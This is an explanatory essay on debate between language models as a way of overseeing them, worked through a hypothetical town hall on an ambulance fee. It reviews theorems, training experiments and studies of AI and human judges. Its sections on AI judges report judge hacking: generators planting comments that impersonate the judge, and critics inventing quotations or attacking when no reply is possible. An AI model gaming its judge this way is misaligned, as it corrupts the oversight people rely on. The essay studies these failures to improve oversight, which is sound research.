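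chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For the 100-step forecast, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the forecast fails. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies support it, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

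Stability also reduces the amount of training needed. If each claim splits into ten and the argument is three levels deep, a debater who searches at random will catch a single error about once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, training needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful signal.

Under the theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, provided that the prover can answer every smaller question correctly. An estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, even if the argument is unstable, with computing power not far above the prover's. But the computing power the estimator needs includes a factor of 2³ʳ, where r is the number of claims per round, so going from two claims to five multiplies this factor by 512.

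The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs the correct answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The paper includes no experiments and treats the use of the protocol with LLMs as an open question.

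### How little a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures something else, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. The researchers call this its Debate Query Complexity. If a circuit of s simple logical operations can compute the answer to a question, then

bits to inspect ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

This is about 23 bits for a calculation with a million operations and about 33 for one with a billion. In general, the number can't be much lower, because when a question's answer depends on every part of its input, the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

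This result limits only how much the judge reads. Somebody still has to arrange the debate so that it contains the right 33 bits, and if neither debater can find the error in an obfuscated argument, reading less of the transcript won't reveal it. A person also needs much more than a single bit to make a judgment. To decide whether one entry in the call records supports a claim, people at the town hall would first have to learn what the entry means and where it fits in the argument.

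### Letting the systems settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the two systems work together to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. Each reads the other's argument, looks for the point on which the disagreement depends, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides. This process is meant to give the judge one narrow point to check instead of two long cases.

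The researchers tested this on 620 difficult exam questions on which two LLMs disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small LLMs. Averaged over 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models, accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't reply to each other | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |

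Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. But the two systems agreed on at least 96% of questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so in practice the systems decided the answers. They agreed on the wrong answer for more than a third of the questions, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". A judge who always accepted the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation, but a judge might not know which model was better.

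The method also assumes that both systems are broadly honest, whereas debate is meant to work when one of them isn't. With stronger judges, the method lost its advantage and debate did slightly better. At a public event, early agreement would leave the audience with nothing to judge, but looking for the point of disagreement would still be useful preparation. Two LLMs could compare their cases the day before and find, for instance, that they agree on how many calls the fee would prevent but not on how many of those would be serious. The event could then focus on the second question.

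### A judge who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate define what is correct by human judgment, so the judge in them can't be wrong. The paper instead starts with a person who sometimes errs and must decide whether to accept a claim from a single LLM.

Its main example is a conference schedule that an LLM claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, asks the LLM for the relevant records and checks them against the originals. A failed check means rejection. If there are J requirements and the person carries out each check correctly with probability c, every passed check multiplies the evidence by

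1 / (1 − c/J).

The organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of approving a schedule with a conflict. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects the schedule by default.

With 100 requirements, a perfect checker and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 299 passed checks. That is about three times as many as checking each requirement once, because random draws often repeat. If the checker is a person who is right 95% of the time, the organiser needs 314, and a single mistake can cause a good schedule to be rejected. The guaranteed chance that a faultless schedule passes is 0.95³¹⁴, which is practically zero.

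Checking works far better when each check is more likely to find an error. If each check has a one in five chance of exposing a false claim and the person is right 99% of the time, 14 checks are enough. A true claim then passes at least 87% of the time, as long as the LLM always supplies the right records. This again favours arguments that can fail only if many of their parts are wrong.

The paper tested its ideas only in simulations in which one LLM checked another, but it cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. Together the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a serious problem for every method in which one small judgment decides the outcome. The last step of a proof is supposed to be easy to judge, but people evidently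 disagree about steps even when they see nothing else.

### From one ideal judge to an audience

Tests with people have been much rarer than theorems. The OpenAI team tried structured debate and some cross-examination with human debaters and judges, and stopped at a problem it couldn't fix. Neither of the 2026 alternatives involved human judges. OpenAI described the theorem in its 2018 proposal as part of "an analogy to complexity theory", which is also a fair description of the later theorems. They can show, before a debate is held, that a set of rules would fail even with a perfect judge, but they can't show that the rules would work with an imperfect one.

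The 2019 rules also assumed that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful. Barnes and colleagues told their judges this, so one clear lie was enough to decide a debate. In a public debate like the town hall, both LLMs may mislead, so catching one in a lie doesn't show that the other is truthful.

Defining the right answer as whatever people judge it to be is less strange for questions of value. If the last disputed point is whether saving the city a million dollars justifies a two-minute delay for some callers, there may be no higher authority than people's considered judgment. But the theorems apply only if there is a single answer, and an audience of 200 people will disagree.

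Unlike a single judge, a large audience can divide up the work. Two hundred volunteers could check all 100 steps of the ambulance forecast in the week before the debate, with two people on each step and an hour's work per person. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both checkers will reject the faulty step about 90% of the time. In about one such exercise in five, both checkers will also reject a sound step, which a second look could correct. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues suggests that real volunteers would do worse, but nobody seems to have tried this on a public question.

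Organisers without 200 volunteers could ask each debater before the event which of its claims could be false without changing its conclusion. If the conclusion depends on every one of 100 claims, the audience should know that before it votes.

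## AI judges in place of people

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can give. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran 512 debates at each of about 100 training steps. Human judges took roughly nine minutes per verdict in the hidden-text experiments of 2024. At that rate, one person would need almost four years of full-time work to judge a single run. With an AI judge, a run cost about $250.

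### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The main test of debate training with an AI judge is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem as the generator, then argued against it as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the generator's final answer was right.

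The judge was frozen, so it did not learn from the debates. On its own, it could solve about two thirds of the problems. The generator began slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, which was then grading the work of a model that was better at math.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If r is the share of verdicts in the generator's favour,

generator's reward = r
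critic's reward = 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because they wanted to imitate tasks without an answer key.

Training of this kind invites reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task. Here that means judge hacking. To detect it, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

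MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions early in training and another 100 later on, and 70 are right each time:

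| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Share of all solutions accepted | 73% | 96% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The generator's reward has risen by nearly a third, although it solves no more problems than before.

### With and without a critic

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

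With a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge alone and perfect marking.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and by the paper's own account its statistics are overconfident because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The judge's stability matters more in practice, because without a way to measure accuracy, nobody can tell when to stop training before the hacking starts.

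However, the two training methods differed in more than the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and about half of the training went to the critic's role. These differences may explain some of the delay in hacking, and perhaps some of the higher peak.

In another experiment, the judge saw two rival solutions and had to say which was better. The generator learned to hack the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The two solutions didn't respond to each other, whereas the critic had replied directly to what the generator wrote. The result is preliminary, but it should worry anyone who plans to have two LLMs give prepared speeches and then ask an audience to pick one.

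### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. According to the team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the generator's accuracy also collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by deducting reward for any excess, prevented this. However, a limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake, even when a longer explanation would help the judge.

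The critic's usual instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. By late in training it rarely confirmed them, because it would have earned no reward for persuading the judge that a solution was right. Some of its objections were useful, such as those pointing out steps the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

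In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever way that was. The critic improved only slowly. Another version showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so convincing this judge was evidently the harder task for it.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the generator had misread the problem. The judge often believed the critic. Letting the generator reply made the weaker judge more reliable, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. A reply made no difference to the normal judge's reliability.

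The DeepMind researchers dislike these habits but can tolerate them. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they discard the critic and keep only the generator's first answer, so even a lying critic is useful if it forces the generator to write sound solutions. In a public debate, the audience hears the critic too, so training that succeeds by this standard could still produce a debater unfit for that setting.

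### A failing judge and an improving solver

Wells and colleagues found that debate training can improve a model's solutions even while the judge gets worse. They trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, as both generator and critic on easier mathematics problems, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to criticize every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first said the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

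The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the share of correct solutions kept rising and ended higher than in training without a critic. This is possible because the training method compares each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts a correct solution 10% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones.

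The team describes the evidence as preliminary. They ran each method once and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison method. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, training with a critic did about as well as training without one.

The DeepMind critics hacked their judge much less. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference partly to the other team's easier problems, which that team's model could mostly solve before training. Length may also matter, since the DeepMind critics had at most 150 words, while a turn in the other experiment could run to 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always spoke last and had no reason to be honest. They suggest penalising the critic for false criticisms or having both sides write their closing statements at the same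 time.

A judge like this one might be adequate for training, where right answers need to do better than wrong ones over thousands of debates. It would be useless to a council holding a town hall, because there is only one debate and people will act on the verdict.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines what determines whether a critic helps. It tests five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. The debater proposes its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, which makes the comparison with a single adviser fairer than in earlier work.

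Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and came mainly from judges getting better at rejecting wrong answers. The critic helped only in pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

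Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post updated in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a set of mathematics problems and describe the result more simply: debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggested in 2019 that human judges might have such a threshold too.

If the second condition also holds for people, it is a problem for live debates. Someone at the town hall can't look up call records during the next speech, so they have to take each claim on trust. A five-minute pause before the vote, with the disputed records on the screen, would give them time to check one or two.

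The evidence on longer exchanges is mixed. In the five pairs, the critic's first statement helped, but rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) approximated training by generating many solutions and critiques with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favoring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal to the critique raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on proofs. The main results rest on only 28 questions.

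Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. The DeepMind researchers concluded the opposite, because a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator helped no more than no critic at all. The results may differ because choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on the critic than full training does. Over a long training run, a generator has time to learn what a fixed critic tends to miss.

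### How AI and human verdicts differ

All of these experiments used problems with a correct answer. Contested motions have no correct answer, so researchers can test only whether AI judges rate speeches on them as people do. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 LLMs to rate 631 of the opening speeches that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, using the same five-point scale as human reviewers.

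Some of the LLMs agreed with individual people at least as well as those people agreed with each other. The stronger models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did, but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

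Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five AI judges they chose preferred these to the human experts' speeches. The judges included models from Anthropic and Meta, so favouritism towards their own maker's text can't explain the whole result. Style might explain it, because the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, which AI judges tend to reward.

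No people rated the new speeches, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed with the AI judges. This gap is important for debates between LLMs because the evidence that AI judges resemble human ones comes from speeches by people and by systems from 2020 or earlier, and it may not hold for the polished prose of current models. The study also covers only opening speeches, so it doesn't show how AI judges treat replies.

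### An independent check

Suppose that AI judges eventually match people's accuracy. People would still be useful if they made different mistakes.

The AI judges in these experiments were similar to the systems they judged. The DeepMind researchers note that their judge and their trained model have similar designs and training data. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge* was similarly concerned that a critic from the judge's model family might miss the same errors as the judge.

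Adding a second AI judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one AI judge learned to write misleading answers that also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a popular test with a different AI judge. The paper warns against relying on a single LLM judge and recommends, among other things, combining several. Such tricks may spread easily because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem is. In the DeepMind results, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did.

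A human judge who is less accurate than an AI judge can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI judge accepts 10 of 100 false claims about ambulance fees, and a human panel accepts 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 3 false claims will get past both. If the panel accepts every false claim the AI judge accepts, all 10 will. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, human and AI judges agreed only slightly more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, which suggests the first case is closer to the truth.

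People can be swayed by a confident style and by common misconceptions, and LLMs may share some of those misconceptions because they learn from text that people wrote. Requiring both a human audience and an AI judge to accept a claim might therefore miss some errors, and it would also reject more true claims. It would be better to treat a disagreement between them as a reason to look at the evidence again. If a town hall audience believes a figure that the AI judge rejects, or the reverse, a council official could check the call records behind it.

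People also can't read everything, since one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, according to the DeepMind blog post. Under its proposal, people design the rules of debate and audit the results. Auditing takes much less time than judging. At nine minutes each, a person could review a random sample of 100 debates in 15 hours. A tactic that appeared in 90% of solutions, like impersonating the judge, would be obvious within the first few.

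### Authority over questions of value

A more accurate judge doesn't help decide whether saving money justifies a longer wait for some callers, because that question has no correct answer. The residents' votes matter here because they are the ones who will pay the fee or wait for the ambulance. An AI judge would weigh money against risk in a way set by its training and instructions, which the residents wouldn't have chosen and couldn't vote to change.

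AI judges may also be easier to mislead on questions with no objective truth to check against. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that an LLM judge may then be much less able to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

But the 200 people in the hall aren't the whole city either. Residents who are ill, work at night or care for a relative are less likely to be there, and some of them are among the most likely to need an ambulance. An organiser could instruct an AI judge to consider absent residents' interests, or ask it to predict what a representative group of residents would decide after careful discussion.

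Research on AI in public deliberation gives this idea only limited support. The Habermas Machine worked from its participants' own opinions and criticisms, so it helped them express a judgement without making it for them. Predictions of what residents would decide also have to be tested against real discussions, which is why *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard. So far, LLMs have been poor at predicting how individuals change their minds.

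People often hand over value judgements to councillors and courts, and they could choose to hand some over to an AI system. But voters can remove a councillor, and a losing party can usually appeal against a court's decision, so a city that wanted an AI judge to decide would need to provide similar safeguards. If the main problem is who attends, choosing residents at random and paying them for the evening is a more direct remedy.

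### What the public learns

If an AI judge decides, residents get a verdict they may not be able to explain to a neighbour who disagrees. The audience also affects what the debaters say. Slonim and colleagues argued that a debater competing for human votes has to make arguments people can follow. A debater that doesn't need those votes may not. The DeepMind generator was instructed to give reasoning that a less capable judge could easily follow, but without a critic it learned to write fake comments from the judge, which would teach a human reader nothing.

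This is a good argument for having an audience, but a weaker one for letting the audience decide. People can listen and learn without voting. There is also little evidence that they learn much, because what people picked up in the rap-battle study and the persuasion experiments of 2026 could be false. A resident who only wants to understand the fee might find four pages of checked facts more useful than an evening of speeches.

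Voting may make people listen more carefully, because they know they will have to choose. None of the experiments with human judges tested this, since every participant had to give a verdict. An organiser could test it by asking a random half of the audience to vote and the other half only to watch, then giving everyone the same ten factual questions a week later.

An AI judge could still assist at a debate decided by an audience vote. While the audience votes, it could assess each factual claim in the speeches and cite the record it used. The organiser should show these assessments only after collecting the votes, because otherwise many people might follow the AI judge and their verdict would no longer be an independent check. If the assessments showed that an important figure was wrong, the organiser could hold a second vote and publish both results.

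## Debaters without opinions

An LLM that argues against the ambulance fee would argue for it if the organiser changed one line of its instructions. Long before computers existed, people distrusted speakers who would argue either side. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who wants to understand a disputed question must hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest".

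Mill made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student can learn a proof without hearing anyone deny it. He thought that the truth in morals, politics and religion depends on weighing conflicting reasons, and that three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for a different one. In his view, people who can't answer the other side have no good ground for preferring their own. Hearing the other side's arguments from their own teachers isn't enough, because the teachers supply the refutations at the same time and the students never feel how strong the arguments are.

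A teacher who explains an opponent's argument often wants it to fail. Having two LLMs debate assigned sides partly solves this problem, because each is instructed to make its argument succeed. Mill also wanted people to hear arguments in their most persuasive form, and the persuasion experiments of 2026 suggest that current LLMs are good at presenting them that way.

Mill also accepted substitutes for sincere opponents. He wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He praised Socratic dialogue and, with reservations, the formal disputations of medieval universities, and wanted teachers to invent something to replace them. He seems to have preferred a sincere opponent to a skilled substitute, and a skilled substitute to no opponent. A debate between LLMs would be such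 a substitute, so the objection matters mainly where a sincere opponent is available and would do better.

### Johnson's defence of the advocate

Lawyers argue for causes they don't believe in, and in 1768 the writer Samuel Johnson defended the practice. Brenner's *Boswell on Johnson on Lawyering* reprints the conversation from James Boswell's biography of Johnson. Boswell, a lawyer himself, asked about supporting a cause you know to be bad. Johnson replied that a lawyer doesn't know whether a cause is good or bad until the judge decides. He said an argument that doesn't convince the lawyer may still convince the judge, in which case the lawyer was wrong about it.

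Boswell then asked whether faking warmth was dishonest. Johnson said everybody knows a lawyer is paid to show warmth for the client, so nobody is deceived. Boswell also worried that lawyers might carry the habit into private life, but Johnson thought this was no more likely than a man paid to tumble on his hands continuing to walk on them in the street.

Johnson's first answer suits a debate about facts. It also relies on rules, since he said a lawyer must state facts fairly and not lie to the judge. A court can punish a lawyer who breaks these rules, but a town hall would need agreed documents and someone to check the speeches against them. The answer works less well for questions of value, because no later verdict can show that a debater's doubts were mistaken. The city can vote on what to do, but the losing side may still have had the better case.

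His second answer holds only if the audience knows that the organiser assigned the sides. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) found that people who knew or suspected that a speaker was an AI system were more critical of its arguments. Telling people that the sides were assigned may likewise make the debaters less persuasive, which is a good reason to tell them.

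The tumbler comparison is the weakest part of the defence when the speaker is an LLM. A lawyer's friends can tell when the lawyer has left court, but a resident who hears Claude argue that the fee is harmless may ask Claude about it at home the next morning. The resident could easily mistake the speech for Claude's considered advice. Organisers could reduce the confusion by calling the debaters "For" and "Against" on stage and naming the models in the programme.

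### Students who argued both sides

American college debaters usually have to argue both sides of a motion, and in the 1950s their teachers quarrelled over whether this was ethical. The national topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. The military academy at West Point and the naval academy at Annapolis refused to let their students argue in favour. In 1957, the speech scholar Richard Murphy argued against debating both sides of any motion. He regarded a public statement as a public commitment, so he thought students should study a question until they knew where they stood and then defend that position.

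Defenders of the practice replied that a tournament is an exercise, in which nobody takes a speech as a statement of personal belief. Students who have to argue both sides also learn to test their own opinions. Ronald Greene and Darrin Hicks, who wrote a history of the dispute in 2005, argue that the defenders changed what a debater had to believe in, from the motion to the process of debate. A student could argue for recognising China without believing in it, as long as they believed in free and full discussion. Greene and Hicks criticise this ideal, which they connect with Cold War ideas about what made American citizens different.

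The dispute applies only partly to machines. Murphy worried about what insincere speaking does to the speaker, and an LLM has no character to corrupt. But the main benefit his opponents claimed disappears too, because there is no student to learn from arguing both sides, so any benefit has to go to the audience. Murphy's point about commitment still applies to the organisers, because a public event before a council vote is not a classroom exercise and they are responsible for what they put on stage.

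The political theorist Manin argues that political deliberation should be an organised confrontation between opposing views, in which participants accept that the other side must also be heard. Someone has to arrange such a confrontation, and people who sincerely hold the opposing views don't always take part.

### An assigned critic and a sincere one

Two experiments at Berkeley tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. One of the researchers describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

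In the first experiment, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and all of them favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then saw preprogrammed messages that seemed to come from the other three. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

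Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. The devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they were right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, reported the second experiment. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed from a script. The script stayed the same, but what the others knew about the accomplice varied:

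| What the group knew | Effect on the solutions people produced afterwards |
|---|---|
| She disagreed sincerely, and nobody had asked her to | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| She was playing devil's advocate, and her own view was unknown | No such benefit |
| She was playing devil's advocate and really agreed with the majority | No such benefit |
| She was playing devil's advocate and really believed what she argued | No such benefit |

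Surprisingly, the benefit disappeared in the last row because the experimenter had asked the critic to make her arguments, even though everyone knew that she believed them. Spirituality & Health suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since they can't persuade her to change her position. If this is right, a genuine opinion would give an LLM no advantage on stage once the audience knew that the organiser had assigned its side.

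However, the sincere dissenter was also following a script, so the difference came from what the group thought of her rather than from her actual convictions. The experiment shows that the same words can have different effects depending on why listeners think someone is saying them. It doesn't show that sincere people find better arguments, because it held the arguments constant. It would be dishonest for an organiser to present an LLM as a sincere dissenter to make its arguments more effective.

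The experiment also differed from a debate because the dissenter faced a group that agreed with the participant, and the participants were discussing the problem themselves. The philosopher Callard, in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, distinguishes a devil's advocate, who checks a view that the group already shares, from two contestants who compete on equal terms. A town hall with two LLMs looks more like a contest. It becomes more like the experiment if most of the audience supports the fee, because the debater against it then looks like a critic the organiser appointed to oppose the majority. The researchers also counted thoughts and solutions, which is weak evidence of whether people reached better verdicts.

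No direct replication seems to exist, but related experiments had roughly similar results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others really disagreed, and some also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups looking only for information that supported their preference. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found less continued investment in a failing choice among groups that had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore help a group whose members already disagree, even if it is a poor replacement for real disagreement.

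Hard work may make up for some of the missing sincerity. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff, after choosing a stock, have to spend several days writing the case against buying it. She calls the effect "like a clone of authentic dissent". But the benefit goes to the people who write the case, and they lose it if an LLM writes the case for them in 15 seconds. Before the ambulance debate, an organiser could ask audience members to spend five minutes writing down the best argument against their own position.

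### Whether LLMs have opinions

Philosophers disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs, partly because they disagree about what a belief is. Some think an LLM has none. In their view, it writes what a person with a given opinion would probably write, and can do the same for the opposite opinion, as a novelist writes dialogue for characters who disagree. Others treat belief as a pattern of behaviour, so a system believes fees are unfair if people can predict its answers in many situations by supposing that it does. A stricter view requires an internal state that represents fees as unfair and guides what the system does, so researchers would have to look for it in the model's computations.

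It is also unclear whether an LLM asserts anything when it debates. People who assert something normally vouch for it, so others can ask for their reasons, rely on what they said and blame them if it was false. An LLM can give reasons, but it has no job or reputation of its own to lose. One could conclude that it asserts nothing, or that its developer vouches for what it says, as an employer does for a spokesperson. The problem matters less in a debate than in ordinary conversation, because even a human debater with an assigned side isn't vouching for the motion. But somebody still has to answer for a debater's factual claims, such as that 40 people delayed calling an ambulance last year.

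*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) explains why belief matters to the 2018 proposal. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments treated lying as defending a false answer, but a liar must also believe the answer is false. A debater that believed the wrong answer it was given might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one, and the opponent would lose its advantage.

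To test this, the team needed to know what the models believed. They collected 300 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and put each one to four models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times. They took the most frequent answer as the model's view, then reworded the question to see whether the view changed. To measure how much answers varied, they used entropy, which for a question with two possible answers is

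entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of times the model gives the first answer. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that splits four to one scores 0.72. The maximum is 1.

The team dropped every question on which any of the four models changed its answer after rewording, which left 145 of the 300. At least one model was inconsistent on 52% of the questions. The models' average rate of inconsistency must lie between 13%, if no two ever changed their answers on the same question, and 52%, if all four always did so together. Most people would expect a person with a firm opinion to be more consistent, though people also answer differently when pollsters reword a question.

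On the remaining questions, the models' views formed regular patterns. For example, all of them consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. When choosing a side to defend, the models also rarely went against the view the researchers had measured, unless the researchers described a judge who disagreed with it. This is good evidence that LLMs have leanings, meaning stable tendencies to answer one way. Carro and colleagues admit that their test of belief is relatively weak, and a tendency that survives rewording may still not satisfy the stricter position.

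LLMs may also not understand the debates they take part in. De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a GPT-4-era model. In 28, the model followed formal rules about when to question, challenge or withdraw a claim, and 11% of the human participants said they had changed their minds. The researchers then asked four other LLMs to assess the transcripts. The models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were also less consistent than people. On average, they picked the side whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

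De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a system can keep up a convincing debate without understanding what it is saying. Their results don't quite establish this, because the models that failed to assess the debates weren't the ones that had argued in them. The annotators also agreed only moderately (0.41) on who had won, and the models are now several generations old. But the conclusion is a useful warning to audiences, who tend to take fluency as a sign of understanding.

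### What a leaning does to a debate

Whether or not an AI debater's leaning counts as an opinion, it could spoil a debate by making the debater argue its assigned side weakly or drift towards agreement with its opponent.

Carro and colleagues tested the first possibility in 2025 by having the four models argue both sides of all 145 questions against one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were rated more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. This suggests that an organiser who assigns sides at random will get one model arguing for the side it favours and another arguing less persuasively than it could.

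The same study contains evidence against that reading. The researchers had another LLM compare a model's arguments for each side of a question, without telling it which side the model favoured. This second LLM usually rated the arguments *against* the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to LLMs.

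A simpler explanation is that the favoured side was often easier to defend. If models trained on similar text share moral leanings, the judge probably shared the debaters' leanings too. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, whoever argued for it. Debaters might have lost when arguing against their own view because the judge also disagreed with that side, however hard they tried. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have two models with opposite leanings on a question argue the same side. If the model that favours that side does better, its leaning affects its performance.

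Carro and colleagues required consistent positions in their 2026 experiment to prevent the other problem, drift. Without this rule, a debater defending a false statement might exploit vague wording until it was saying the same thing as its opponent. In the supersonic aircraft example, it could claim that the United States "mainly did research" in the 1970s while admitting that Concorde existed and that the government restricted it. The rule required each debater to tie its specific statement to a general position. For the false side, that position was that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

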